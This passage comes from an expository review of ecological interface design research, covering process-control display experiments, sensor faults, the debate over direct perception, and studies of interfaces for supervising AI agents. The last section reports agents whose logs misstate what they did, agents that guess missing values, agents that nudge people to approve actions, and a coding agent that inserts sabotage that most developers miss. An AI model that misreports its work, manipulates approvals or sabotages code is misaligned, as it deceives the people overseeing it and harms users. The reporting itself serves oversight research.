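The pattern in the table was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but each average in it came from six operators who each faced that situation once. The expert who scored them watched live, so presumably knew which displays they were using. Lau and colleagues also adjusted the scores for workload, which the displays seemed to affect, so the adjusted scores don't show the displays' full effect on performance. The study is still some of the best evidence for the method, because it used real operators and compared the ecological displays with a fairly good alternative as well as an old one.

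*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) tested three displays with professional operators, who used an industrial simulator to monitor a process, diagnose problems and respond to them. One group used their existing displays, a second used an ecological display based only on an analysis of the work domain, and a third used an ecological display that also included information from an analysis of operators' tasks. Both ecological groups finished faster and took fewer control actions than the group with the existing displays. Only the group with task information also made better diagnoses and had better performance scores.

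That result is evidence against relying on the work domain alone. Operators spend much of their time on tasks that designers can foresee, and a display can support both these and unforeseen tasks. Burns and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the nuclear experiment and recommended combining ecological displays with task-based ones.

Professionals may also need more training than an experiment allows. The crews in the nuclear study had about seven hours of training. In *The effect of display type on process control performance* (2009), operators detected problems quickly with an ecological display and saw its potential, but had not fully mastered it after brief training.

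### Seeing and acting

Most of these comparisons changed several features of the interface at once, so they can't show which one helped. Bennett and colleagues at Wright State University tried to separate the effect of graphics from that of direct manipulation. They used a simulated flexible manufacturing system, a factory in which computers schedule parts through machines that can each do several jobs. A human supervisor steps in to move urgent parts up the queue, change a machine's job or limit how many parts are in progress.

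The researchers built four interfaces. Each had either a graphical display or one made up of text and numbers, and the supervisor gave commands either by clicking and dragging with a mouse or by pressing keys. The supervisor could move a part up the queue by dragging it with the mouse, but this took seven steps with the keyboard.

Six graduate students each ran 32 simulated ten-hour shifts, eight with each interface. The controls mainly affected how efficiently the students gave commands. On those measures, the mouse version did better in all 18 significant comparisons between interfaces with different controls. The graphics mainly affected how well the factory ran, including whether it met its production targets. Graphical interfaces did better than text ones in all 36 significant comparisons of factory performance.

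The factory also ran better with the mouse, as measured by a score that combined all the production measures. The simulation paused while people entered a command, so the difference didn't come from production time lost to typing. Bennett and colleagues think the keyboard broke the continuous loop between perceiving and acting. A more ordinary explanation is that people lost track of the factory while working through the seven steps.

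With the interface that combined graphics and mouse control, supervisors tended to move parts up the queue before they were late, whereas with the other three interfaces they tended to do so after production had fallen behind.

The number of significant results makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of them came from the same six people and many of the measures used the same production records. Four of the measures, for instance, summarised the gap between planned and actual output in different ways. The researchers had also made the task harder after a preliminary study in which most measures showed no difference between an ecological interface and a text one. This was reasonable, because an easy task can hide a real benefit, but it means the advantage may be small in a factory that runs predictably.

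The experiment also doesn't show why the graphics helped. The text version left out higher-level information that the graphical one included, and its users had to switch between five displays to see everything. They might have done much better with a single text screen that included the missing numbers.

### More information or a better picture?

Other comparisons have the same problem. The ecological display for DURESS shows mass and energy balances that an ordinary diagram omits, so its users have more information as well as better graphics. If the information accounts for the benefit, a plant could add a few calculated numbers to its existing screens instead of redesigning them. Testing this would require a third group using the ordinary diagram with the same balances written as numbers.

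Ham and Yoon compared three displays for the cooling system of a simulated nuclear plant. Students detected faults better when the display explicitly linked the plant's processes to the balances they served. Lau and colleagues point out that this study tested the content of an ecological display without fully testing the configural graphics that usually go with it. The result therefore suggests that the content is valuable in itself.

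Burns (2000) varied the arrangement of information instead. In a simulated conventional power plant, students used one of three ecological displays, which differed in how closely they grouped related items in space and in time. Students made the fastest and most accurate diagnoses with the display that grouped items closely in both, even though it showed no more data than the others.

But people detected faults fastest with a less integrated display, which put related items close together in space but not in time. Detection and diagnosis may call for different layouts because an operator can detect a fault by noticing one odd value, but has to follow means-ends links down to a component to diagnose it. Operators might do better with an overview for monitoring and a more integrated view for diagnosis than with either layout alone.

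Extra information often requires extra sensors, which makes the comparison even less equal. An experiment may then measure the value of an added sensor, such as a flow meter, as much as the value of the graphics. *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets* (Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr, 2020) examines the case in which both interfaces have equivalent sensors.

Many of the baselines were also weak. *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design* (St-Cyr, 2006) used a baseline that gave each sensor its own indicator, an approach ecological designers had been criticising since 1990. Researchers defend such baselines by arguing that real control rooms look like this. Bennett and colleagues report that a modern, profitable factory they knew used displays much like the worst of their four, though they acknowledge that this is only one example. Beating such a display shows that the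 ecological one would improve on current practice, but not that it would beat a good display designed by some other method.

In most of these experiments, the researchers who tested the ecological display had also helped design it, so they had much more reason to refine it than the alternative. A better test would have one team design the best ecological display it could, a second team design the best rival display using data from the same sensors, and a third run the experiment.

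In a 2019 review of more than thirty years of work, Bennett and Flach concluded that ecological interface design had been "remarkably successful" at improving performance in law-driven domains such as process control. They also found that researchers had largely ignored intent-driven domains, such as information retrieval, and had done few studies of displays that use senses other than sight. Bennett and Flach advocate the approach and chose which studies to include, so a more sceptical reviewer might have been less enthusiastic. The neglect of intent-driven domains is hard to dispute, because even the cruise control and air traffic displays are for domains in which physics determines most of what can happen.

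### How one bad reading spreads

Vicente and Rasmussen recognised in 1992 that operators might keep trusting an ecological display when its data were wrong, and Vicente discussed the problem again in a 2002 review. A graphic that combines several readings can look convincing even if one of them is false.

Take the DURESS reservoir again, with 8 units of water flowing in each second and 6 flowing out. It holds 50 units at 40 °C and receives 320 units of energy a second. Now suppose the outflow meter sticks at 9. On a panel of separate gauges, one reading would be wrong. On the ecological display, the error also affects everything the computer calculates from that reading:

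- The side of the water graphic leans the wrong way, implying that the volume is falling by 1 unit a second when it is really rising by 2.
- The computer multiplies the outflow by the temperature to get the energy leaving the reservoir, so it shows 9 × 40 = 360 units a second instead of 240. The energy graphic therefore implies a loss of 40 units a second when there is really a gain of 80.

The two graphics are consistent, and an operator who trusted them might let in more water when the reservoir was already filling.

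However, the display also helps the operator catch the error. The water level is rising while the graphic implies it should fall, so 3 units a second are unaccounted for. Either the meter is wrong or water is getting in by some unmeasured route. If that water were cold, the reservoir would cool, but the temperature is holding at 40 °C, so the operator has good reason to suspect the meter. Separate gauges would contain the same clues, but the operator would have to do the arithmetic.

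### When the display fills in a missing sensor

This check works only if the plant measures each quantity independently. Sensors cost money, so a plant might have no outflow meter and let the computer calculate the outflow from the inflow and the change in level. With 8 units flowing in and the level rising by 2, it would correctly show an outflow of 6. But the calculation assumes that mass is conserved and that all the water leaves through the outlet. The graphic would then always look consistent, whatever went wrong:

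| What goes wrong | With an outflow meter | With a calculated outflow |
|---|---|---|
| The reservoir leaks 3 units a second | Shows 6. The graphic implies a rise of 2, but the level falls by 1. | Shows 9. The graphic implies a fall of 1, and the level falls by 1. |
| The inflow meter reads 5 instead of 8 | Shows 6. The graphic implies a fall of 1, but the level rises by 2. | Shows 3. The graphic implies a rise of 2, and the level rises by 2. |

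In the right-hand column, the leak looks like high demand, and the bad inflow reading produces a second false number that hides the error in the reading. A fault can show up as a broken constraint only if the computer hasn't already used that constraint to fill in a missing reading.

*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) reports tests with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Sensor failures did not seem to harm people's ability to keep the plant steady with either an ecological or a conventional display, but diagnosis was more vulnerable. Higher-level information seemed to help when it came from dedicated sensors, but people's diagnoses were less accurate when the computer derived it from measurements taken elsewhere in the plant.

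In a later paper, Reising and Penelope Sanderson compared an ecological display with a piping and instrumentation diagram, each with either a full set of sensors or a barely adequate one. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set. With the barely adequate set, performance dropped much more sharply on the ecological display and ended up slightly, but not significantly, worse than on the diagram.

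The worry about convincing graphics is therefore justified when a plant has few sensors. Paying for new screens without also replacing the instruments might not improve diagnosis. Reising extended the abstraction hierarchy to show which instruments a display needs, so that designers can find missing ones before building it. Where a new sensor would be too expensive, they could at least draw calculated values differently from measured ones, perhaps with a dashed outline. Operators would then know that a calculated outflow can't confirm the readings used to calculate it.

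Operators also need to be able to trace a suspicious shape to its source. In the Delft air traffic experiment, links between conflict zones and aircraft helped people diagnose false position reports in complex traffic. A reservoir display could similarly highlight the sensors used to draw an edge when the operator points at it.

### Noisy sensors

A sensor can also be noisy, with readings that jump around the true value instead of sticking at a false one. Noise should be a particular problem for graphics that show differences. Suppose the readings for an inflow of 8 and an outflow of 6 can each be off by 1. That is an error of about 12% for the inflow and 17% for the outflow, but the true difference of 2 could appear as anything from 0 to 4. The leaning side of the water graphic would wobble much more noticeably than the edges it connects.

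Sensor noise doesn't seem to have cancelled out the ecological display's benefits. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the simulation. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with a conventional one. They also kept the plant more stable, with fewer and shorter swings around the target.

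But noise is easier to cope with than a stuck sensor. An operator can see that a wobbling line is unreliable and estimate its average position by eye. A meter stuck at 9 looks steady, and watching it for longer doesn't help. St-Cyr and colleagues also measured how well people controlled the plant, and control was the part of the job that held up under sensor failures in Reising's experiment too. Their result is encouraging for ordinary plants with imperfect sensors, but it doesn't remove the concern about diagnosis.

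### Taking the display away

If a display fails completely, operators have to rely on an older one and on what they know. Supporters of ecological displays hope that people who use them will understand the work domain better, and keep that understanding when the display fails. But users could also end up understanding it less well, if they learn to respond to the shapes without thinking about what they represent.

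Students in the six-month DURESS study received no initial training, so they had to discover for themselves how the plant worked. The two groups swapped displays at the end. According to *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019), some students seem to have developed knowledge organised around the plant's functions and goals. Others did not actively reflect on what the display showed, and seem to have ended up with shallow knowledge and a dependence on the interface.

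Borst and colleagues therefore gave some instruction to everyone in their own experiment, which trained 16 aerospace students in basic air traffic control. All learned five rules for resolving conflicts between two aircraft, such as sending the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Half also had the solution space diagram during most of their training. On the second of two half-days, the researchers took the diagram away, and after some practice both groups took a final test on a plain radar screen. The analysis left out one student from each group whose results were outliers.

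In the test, both groups kept all aircraft safely apart, and they did not differ significantly in how accurately or quickly they resolved conflicts. In one scenario, a third aircraft made the usual rule for a right-angled crossing unsuitable. Three of the seven students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven who had trained with it. But in a head-on scenario, two students who had trained with the diagram misidentified the type of conflict, and none of the others did. With so few students, either difference could easily be due to chance.

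The students who had trained with the diagram sent aircraft on significantly shorter detours in four of the five scenarios. Part of the difference arose because students in the other group waited longer before sending aircraft back on course, or hadn't done so when the 90-second scenario ended. The researchers also had everyone think aloud, and analysts who didn't know which group a student was in classified the recordings. Students from the diagram group more often considered several solutions and checked them against other goals, such as keeping aircraft close to their routes. This fits the hope that the display teaches people something about the work domain.

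More reflection isn't always an advantage. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, points out that expert controllers need to be decisive, but students who had trained with the diagram tended to respond more slowly. The extra thought might be a useful stage in learning or confusion at losing a familiar display, and two days of training was too short to tell which.

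Some of what the students learned also depended on the diagram. With it, they steered aircraft just outside a conflict zone and could see exactly when it was safe to turn back. On the plain radar screen, several still tried to be as precise, but turned aircraft back too early and had to correct them. A controller whose display failed during a busy shift could make the same mistake. Instructors could guard against this by teaching larger margins from the start and having trainees practise regularly without the diagram.

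## Is anything on a screen perceived directly?

It isn't clear what the students lost when Borst and colleagues took away their solution space diagram. The diagram may have let them see a property of the traffic directly, or it may have been a code they had learned to read. The founders of ecological interface design had to take a position on this because they promised displays that would let operators rely on direct perception.

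### Picking up or decoding

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace set out the Gibsonian position in 1981, in a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that perception requires inference. They treated an affordance as a disposition. An intact pane of glass is fragile because it would break if struck, and a staircase is climbable in the same sense. The matching disposition in the animal, its *effectivity*, is the ability to climb. Gibsonians hold that natural laws connect such properties to patterns in the light, so the perceiver only has to pick up the patterns.

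Representationalists think people need internal representations to perceive affordances. In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon kept the word "affordance" but used it for an internal representation of what an object is good for. Norman also thinks people need an internal mental process to perceive an affordance, according to *Review of affordances and affordance-based design to address usability*. One of his examples is a computer user who has learned not to click until the cursor changes shape. The user has to learn that a little hand means "you can click here" because no law of physics gives it that meaning.

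Screens seem to support the representationalist view. Light from a real tank of water depends on the water level, whereas light from a picture of a tank depends on which pixels are lit, and a programmer could have connected those pixels to the wrong sensor. A Gibsonian could reply that sensors, wires and processors obey physical laws too, so while everything works, the picture changes only when the water level does. But Gibson required that a pattern occur only when the property is present, at least in the perceiver's normal surroundings, and in a control room those surroundings include stuck meters.

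### An instrument that measures area

Vicente and Rasmussen based their answer on a distinction that the psychologist Sverker Runeson drew in 1977 between *rote* and *smart* instruments. A ruler is a rote instrument. It measures one simple thing, length, and people can use it for many purposes, but to find the area of a triangle they also have to know a formula and do the calculation.

Runeson's example of a smart instrument is the *polar planimeter*, which measures the area of any flat shape. It has two hinged arms. The end of one arm stays fixed to the table, and the user guides a pointer on the end of the other once around the shape's outline. A small wheel on the pointer's arm rolls when that arm moves sideways and slides without turning when it moves lengthwise. If the fixed end is outside the shape, then

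area = length of the pointer's arm × net distance the wheel has rolled

Suppose the arm is 20 centimetres long and the user traces a leaf. If the wheel rolls 3 centimetres further forwards than backwards, the leaf's area is 20 × 3 = 60 square centimetres. The scale on a real planimeter allows for the arm's length, so the user can read off the area without measuring the leaf's length or width.

Runeson suggested that the senses work like a planimeter. A tired person cares more about whether they can sit on something than about its height in centimetres, and a perceptual system could respond to the first property without measuring the second. A representationalist might object that the planimeter does calculate, using a wheel instead of symbols. That seems fair, but the planimeter's user still doesn't have to calculate. Whether the operator has to do a calculation matters more to a display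 designer than whether one takes place.

A panel with one gauge per sensor is like a set of rulers. The water graphic for DURESS is closer to a planimeter, because its leaning side shows the difference between inflow and outflow without the computer or the operator subtracting anything. However, each smart instrument suits only a particular kind of task.

Vicente and Rasmussen describe the designer's job as "inverse ecological optics". Gibson asked what patterns the surroundings produce in light, whereas the designer starts from the constraints of a plant and creates patterns to specify them. Van Paassen and colleagues see a similar idea in a much older instrument, the Sperry artificial horizon, which shows pilots the horizon when cloud hides the real one. The artificial horizon imitates something pilots have seen all their lives, but nobody has ever seen energy flowing into a reservoir.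 The designers of DURESS therefore had to borrow the look of a funnel, and operators have to learn that one edge stands for heat.

### Trusting the designer

Vicente and Rasmussen accept that perception through a computer is not fully direct. They treat directness as a matter of degree, following Gibson, who wrote that some measuring instruments are "closer to perception than others". A telescope shows a distant ship, but the viewer can't explore it as they could a nearby one. A computer is even less direct, because a screen always gives the viewer information about itself as well as about the plant. Vicente and Rasmussen want to make the computer as transparent as possible, so that operators feel they are controlling the process itself.

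The feeling of directness is a poor test of whether perception is direct. Hutchins and colleagues quoted an expert vi user who had that feeling after years of typing cryptic commands. Vicente and Rasmussen's idea of *direct specification* provides a more useful test. It requires the display to show the properties that matter for the operator's goals, related to one another as they are in the plant. A designer can check this against the plant's equations instead of relying on users' feelings.

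Gibson thought another problem with instruments was that they left out "reality testing" when they had already picked out the information. In the ordinary world, someone who doubts what they see can move closer or look from another side. With an instrument, he wrote, "You have to trust the original perceiver," which Vicente and Rasmussen adapt to "You have to trust the designer". Infra-red goggles, for example, preserve the shapes of objects in the dark but lose their colours, and the wearer can't recover the colours by looking harder.

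Operators can partly test a display against reality by moving a valve and watching what changes. This test is much more informative if the display draws on independent sensors. If the display instead calculates missing readings from the others, the calculated readings give the operator no independent evidence about the tank.

### Tools, purposes and history

Some critics think both sides pay too little attention to what people are trying to do. Many of them work in *activity theory*, which began with the Soviet psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Aleksei Leont'ev and studies purposeful activity carried out with tools that a culture has developed. *Affordances in Activity Theory and Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Albrechtsen, Andersen et al., 2001) compares activity theory with the approach behind ecological interface design. Leont'ev divided activity into three levels. The activity as a whole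 has a motive, the actions within it have conscious goals, and the operations that make up each action are automatic responses to conditions. Albrechtsen and colleagues place Gibson's ideas at the level of operations.

Klaus Bærentsen's analysis of hand weapons illustrates the role of history. An archer aims by looking along the arrow, and a practised archer hardly notices the bow. Early guns shot further, but the soldier had to attend to lighting the powder while the target moved. Later guns had a mechanism that lit the powder, so the soldier could concentrate on aiming again. Soldiers could look along the barrel of both kinds of gun, but whether this helped them aim depended on what else they had to do.

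Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012), in *Affordances in HCI*, go further and argue that Gibson's concept can't be extended to technology. They think he succeeded in his aim of explaining how animals perceive their natural habitats, but they propose a separate account for tools, with two parts. A *handling affordance* is what a person can do with the tool, and an *effecter affordance* is what the tool can do to something else. A knife's handle provides the first and its blade the second. Software can separate the two much more. For example, a dialogue box may make it obvious that a user can tick a checkbox but leave it unclear what ticking it will do.

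This distinction fits automation well. When the water tank's controller is in automatic mode, the operator can still drag the valve shut on the screen, but the valve won't stay shut, so the handling affordance remains without the effecter affordance. Kaptelinin and Nardi also argue that direct perception needs a stable relationship between people and their surroundings, which modern technology often doesn't provide. A controller that changes mode by itself is an extreme case of this instability.

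Gibson refused to separate a cultural world from the natural one, and he thought a postbox really does afford posting letters. Vicente and Rasmussen can also point out that the top level of their hierarchy describes purposes, but these are the plant's purposes and don't include what a particular operator learned on the previous panel. In aviation, van Paassen and colleagues found that instruments and pilot certification are so standardised that new displays must at first be added to the existing ones and match their format. A designer who ignored these conventions could represent the physics correctly and still confuse pilots.

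People can also learn the wrong thing from pictures. Yrjö Engeström studied why students tend to think that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the moon, and blamed textbook diagrams that misrepresent the sizes of the sun, moon and Earth and the distances between them. Representationalists could call this a badly learned code, and Vicente and Rasmussen could call it a graphic whose geometry doesn't match its domain, but a better diagram is part of the remedy on both accounts.

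### Acting on a drawing

Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, considers this question for architects and other designers, who spend much of their time working on drawings. He distinguishes what a building affords its users from what a drawing of it affords the designer. Most people can see that they could walk through a doorway, but it takes some training to see in a floor plan that the door could move along the wall. Koutamanis calls possibilities of the second kind *design affordances*. He treats the drawing as a separate, artificial environment, connected to the real one only indirectly, as letters are to the sounds of speech.

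A designer can act on this environment at two levels. In older drawing software, the designer moves a door by moving the lines that represent it, while newer building software lets them move the door as a single object. Skilled designers normally think about doors, but if they have trouble with the software, they start thinking about the lines and menus instead.

Operators probably experience something similar when a pointer won't drag properly during an emergency. But unlike an architect, whose plan may have no building to check it against, an operator works with a plant that already exists. The display shows data from the plant's sensors and sends the operator's commands back to it, so an operator who moves a valve can discover that the display is wrong. This makes using a control room display more like perception than reading a floor plan is, although the operator still has to learn to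 read the display.

### Would it matter in a control room?

If one side were right, operators should behave somewhat differently:

| | If operators pick up constraints from the shapes | If operators learn a code |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | They need practice at noticing the right patterns. | They need to learn what each shape stands for. |
| **New faults** | They should see that something is wrong, even if they have never met the fault. | They should miss it unless they can reason from what the shapes mean. |
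| **Busy periods** | Reading the display should take little attention from early on. | Reading it should take effort until practice makes it automatic. |

The need for training doesn't refute Gibson, because he thought people learn to perceive finer differences. Vicente and Rasmussen were designing for experienced operators who had been through rigorous training programmes, and they wrote that in real systems the interface alone would not be enough. Operators can't learn from experience about a fault that hasn't happened yet, so they also need instruction.

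In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) acknowledge that many attempts to apply the method, including their own, led to usability concerns and misconceptions. The essay *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* corrects one misconception, that these displays share a recognisable form. The method is a way of analysing work, so a designer who copies the funnel from DURESS onto an unrelated system is reusing a display's form without applying the method.

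*Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* (Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues, 2017) tested the total energy display that most pilots had doubted. Novice pilots who learned with it initially flew better and more consistently than a control group, and did not report more mental effort. By the end of training, the two groups' performance did not differ significantly, so the control group evidently learned to manage without the display. Gibsonians would hope for the early advantage, but it could also mean that the display used an easier code.

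The evidence on new faults is just as ambiguous. In the six-month DURESS study, some students came to understand the plant's functions, while others seem to have responded to the shapes without thinking about what they meant. Albrechtsen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that fits the second group. Children from a society without trains could learn the movements for "playing trains", but the game wouldn't mean the same thing to them.

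Vicente and Rasmussen can explain why one display had both effects. They say the same shape can be a *signal* for skill-based behaviour, a *sign* for rule-based behaviour or a *symbol* for knowledge-based behaviour. An operator might adjust a valve while watching the side of the water graphic straighten, and an hour later try to work out why the same side doesn't match the level. If they are right, directness depends on both the display and what the operator is doing at the time.

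Performance under load can't easily distinguish the theories either, because people learn to read a code quickly with practice. Kaptelinin and Nardi accept that extensive learning can make people pick up possible actions "almost immediately", and cite research on the eye movements of chess players. A useful experiment would therefore have to test beginners. One group could see net flow as a leaning line and another as an arbitrary but consistent set of colours, with equal practice and the same data. Both would then face an unfamiliar leak while doing a second task. If the first group did better, designers would know that the match between shape and physics matters, though a representationalist could still say that the line was simply a better code.

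### Advice that holds either way

Most of the design advice holds whichever side is right. Gibsonians want a display's geometry to match the constraints of the plant because the match lets people perceive those constraints. Representationalists want the same match because some codes are much easier to work with than others. Koutamanis gives the example of division, which is easier with decimal numbers than with Roman numerals. People have to learn both systems, but a digit's position shows its value only in the decimal system.

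Both sides also have reason to let operators act and quickly see the result, give them independent readings to check a graphic against, and teach them what the shapes represent. Their reasons for the teaching differ. An instructor who has an hour available should both direct trainees' attention to the relationship between the leaning side and the moving level, as a Gibsonian would, and explain what each edge means, as a representationalist would.

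Even if people can perceive something on a screen directly, a designer can't tell from the theory whether a particular graphic has achieved this, so the theory doesn't justify omitting explanation or user testing. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on supporting "productive thinking". That would be a sensible change, because designers can test whether a display helps people solve problems without settling how perception works.

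Some of what operators need to know also has no natural visual form. Whether a controller is in "automatic" or "manual" depends on its software, so a drawing of the water can't show it. A designer could lock the valve's pointer and add a padlock icon, but operators understand the icon because they have seen padlocks before. A familiar symbol or a plain word will probably convey the mode better than an ingenious new graphic.

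## What should people see when they supervise AI agents?

People who supervise an AI agent see mostly text. An agent here is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that uses software tools over many steps with little supervision. A computer-use agent clicks and types on websites, for instance to order a meal, while a coding agent edits files and runs commands. The interface usually adds each step to a scrolling record.

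Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed 22 such systems, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code. They found six recurring design patterns and a weakness in each:

| Pattern | What the person can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow the agent's steps live or afterwards | The written reasoning may not match what drove the agent, and too much detail overwhelms people. |
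| Control transfer | Pause the agent or take over from it | The agent may leave an action half finished. |
| Watch mode | Supervise directly while the agent is on a sensitive page, such as a bank's | People can watch without paying attention. |
| Custom rules | Decide which actions need approval | Rules can be ambiguous, and an agent may nudge people to approve. |
| Editable memory | Correct or delete what the agent has stored about them | Developers can bury the controls in a settings menu. |
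| Sandbox | See that the agent is working in a closed-off environment | Few interfaces show whether the sandbox is still secure. |

Feng and colleagues want regulators to require such features, as they already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They would start with features that developers have little commercial reason to add, such as a report on the sandbox's condition.

These patterns mostly describe the agent and its surroundings. None displays the work itself, though many coding tools also show a *diff*, which lists the changed lines in each file.

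### Running, stuck or waiting

Pilots of early computerised airliners asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. People watching an AI agent may not even know whether it is doing anything. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025, revised 2026), Liang, Barik and colleagues had 14 employees of a technology company design an interface for a web agent and try it on a coffee chain's website. Participants could choose whether the agent highlighted the button it was about to click, and whether a chat panel listed its actions or its reasoning. Seven lost track of whether the agent was running, stopped, dealing with an error or waiting for them.

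One participant had turned the highlighting off and didn't notice the agent adding four croissants to the cart. Another expected one item at the checkout and found four. The participants were paying close attention, but they had to follow the web page and the chat panel at the same time. Seven had to pause the agent to keep up, and one ignored the chat and watched only the page.

The result shows that an agent can be hard to observe even when all its actions are on the screen. But these people were trying out their own designs for half an hour, so it isn't evidence of how often ordinary users lose track.

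A clear status light would help with the simplest question, but it wouldn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. One participant's design listed only the names of actions. When asked to recommend drinks with oat milk, the agent opened one menu category after another, and the participant couldn't tell whether this was a sensible search or a mistake. The list lacked a means-ends link from each click to its purpose.

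### Checking a finished task

People often leave an agent to work and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows an agent's plan, its actions, summaries of those actions, and screenshots.

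In the first study, participants ran three set tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna appetisers and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In the wrong pizza order, the log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In the aquarium task, the agent six times failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer.

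The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a short text linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

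People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that the agent misread the page.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the evidence. Every participant judged four finished tasks with this display and four with a version of the ordinary display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

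| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For errors that people caught, the difference was 41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62, which gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The reported value is negative because people took less time with the new display. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no effect. Across all tasks, the time saved was smaller (g = −0.29).

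Accuracy improved only slightly with the new display (g = 0.18), by two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people using the ordinary display had rejected. People using the new display were also more confident about the errors they missed (g = 0.85).

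The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Anyone who relied on the ticks was relying on the agent's assessment of its own work. The graphs in Tatasciore's vehicle experiment had a similar weakness, since they omitted whatever the adviser had overlooked.

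Participants could also browse the web, and many redid the task themselves. This may have made results with the two displays more similar than they would be in everyday use, when people would probably check less.

### Several agents at once

One person running several agents cannot read everything they write. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an average adult reads about five. One agent can therefore write six to nine times as fast as its supervisor reads.

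Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents, most often three. The developers watched for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but developers often missed them while busy with another agent.

ParallelPilot tries to fix this with a dashboard. Each task's card is blue while the agent is running, green when it has finished, and blinking yellow when it needs a person. Before the agents start, a planner looks for tasks that would change the same file or depend on each other's results, and suggests an order for them. The planner is the most ecological part of the design because it shows constraints that come from the code and hold whichever agent does the work.

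In the experiment, 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for six similar ones without it.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
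| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63% more jobs per minute with the tool. The last two rows show no significant change, so people noticed much more but didn't feel much better able to act on it. One developer preferred working without the tool, partly because they were "not thinking as hard" with it.

The researchers checked that completed jobs matched real changes in the code, but the developers didn't have to review that code. So the experiment shows that a dashboard can keep agents busy, but it doesn't show whether the dashboard helps people catch bad work. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

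*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows the agent's activity, a timeline of the run and the files it has produced. Eight people used it to answer questions about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time. They took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% on the agent software's own dashboard. One participant's score of 50% on that dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

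The participants saved the most time on questions about output files, which they answered 74 seconds faster. But they studied one finished run at a time, so the experiment can't show whether anyone could supervise an office of working agents.

### Wearing down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current interfaces make people worse at supervising. Users whose agent keeps asking for approval learn to click "yes" without reading. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the skill needed to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, pointing out that operators get the least practice at the tasks they must take over in an emergency.

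Mitchell and colleagues raise another problem, which is specific to AI. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will reward such plans even if nobody intends it, and these plans make careless approval more likely still.

The paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Its claim about approvals is easy to believe. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The evidence that supervising agents erodes people's skills over months is weaker, because it comes largely from self-reports and research on other uses of AI.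 The interface experiments described above were far too short to test it.

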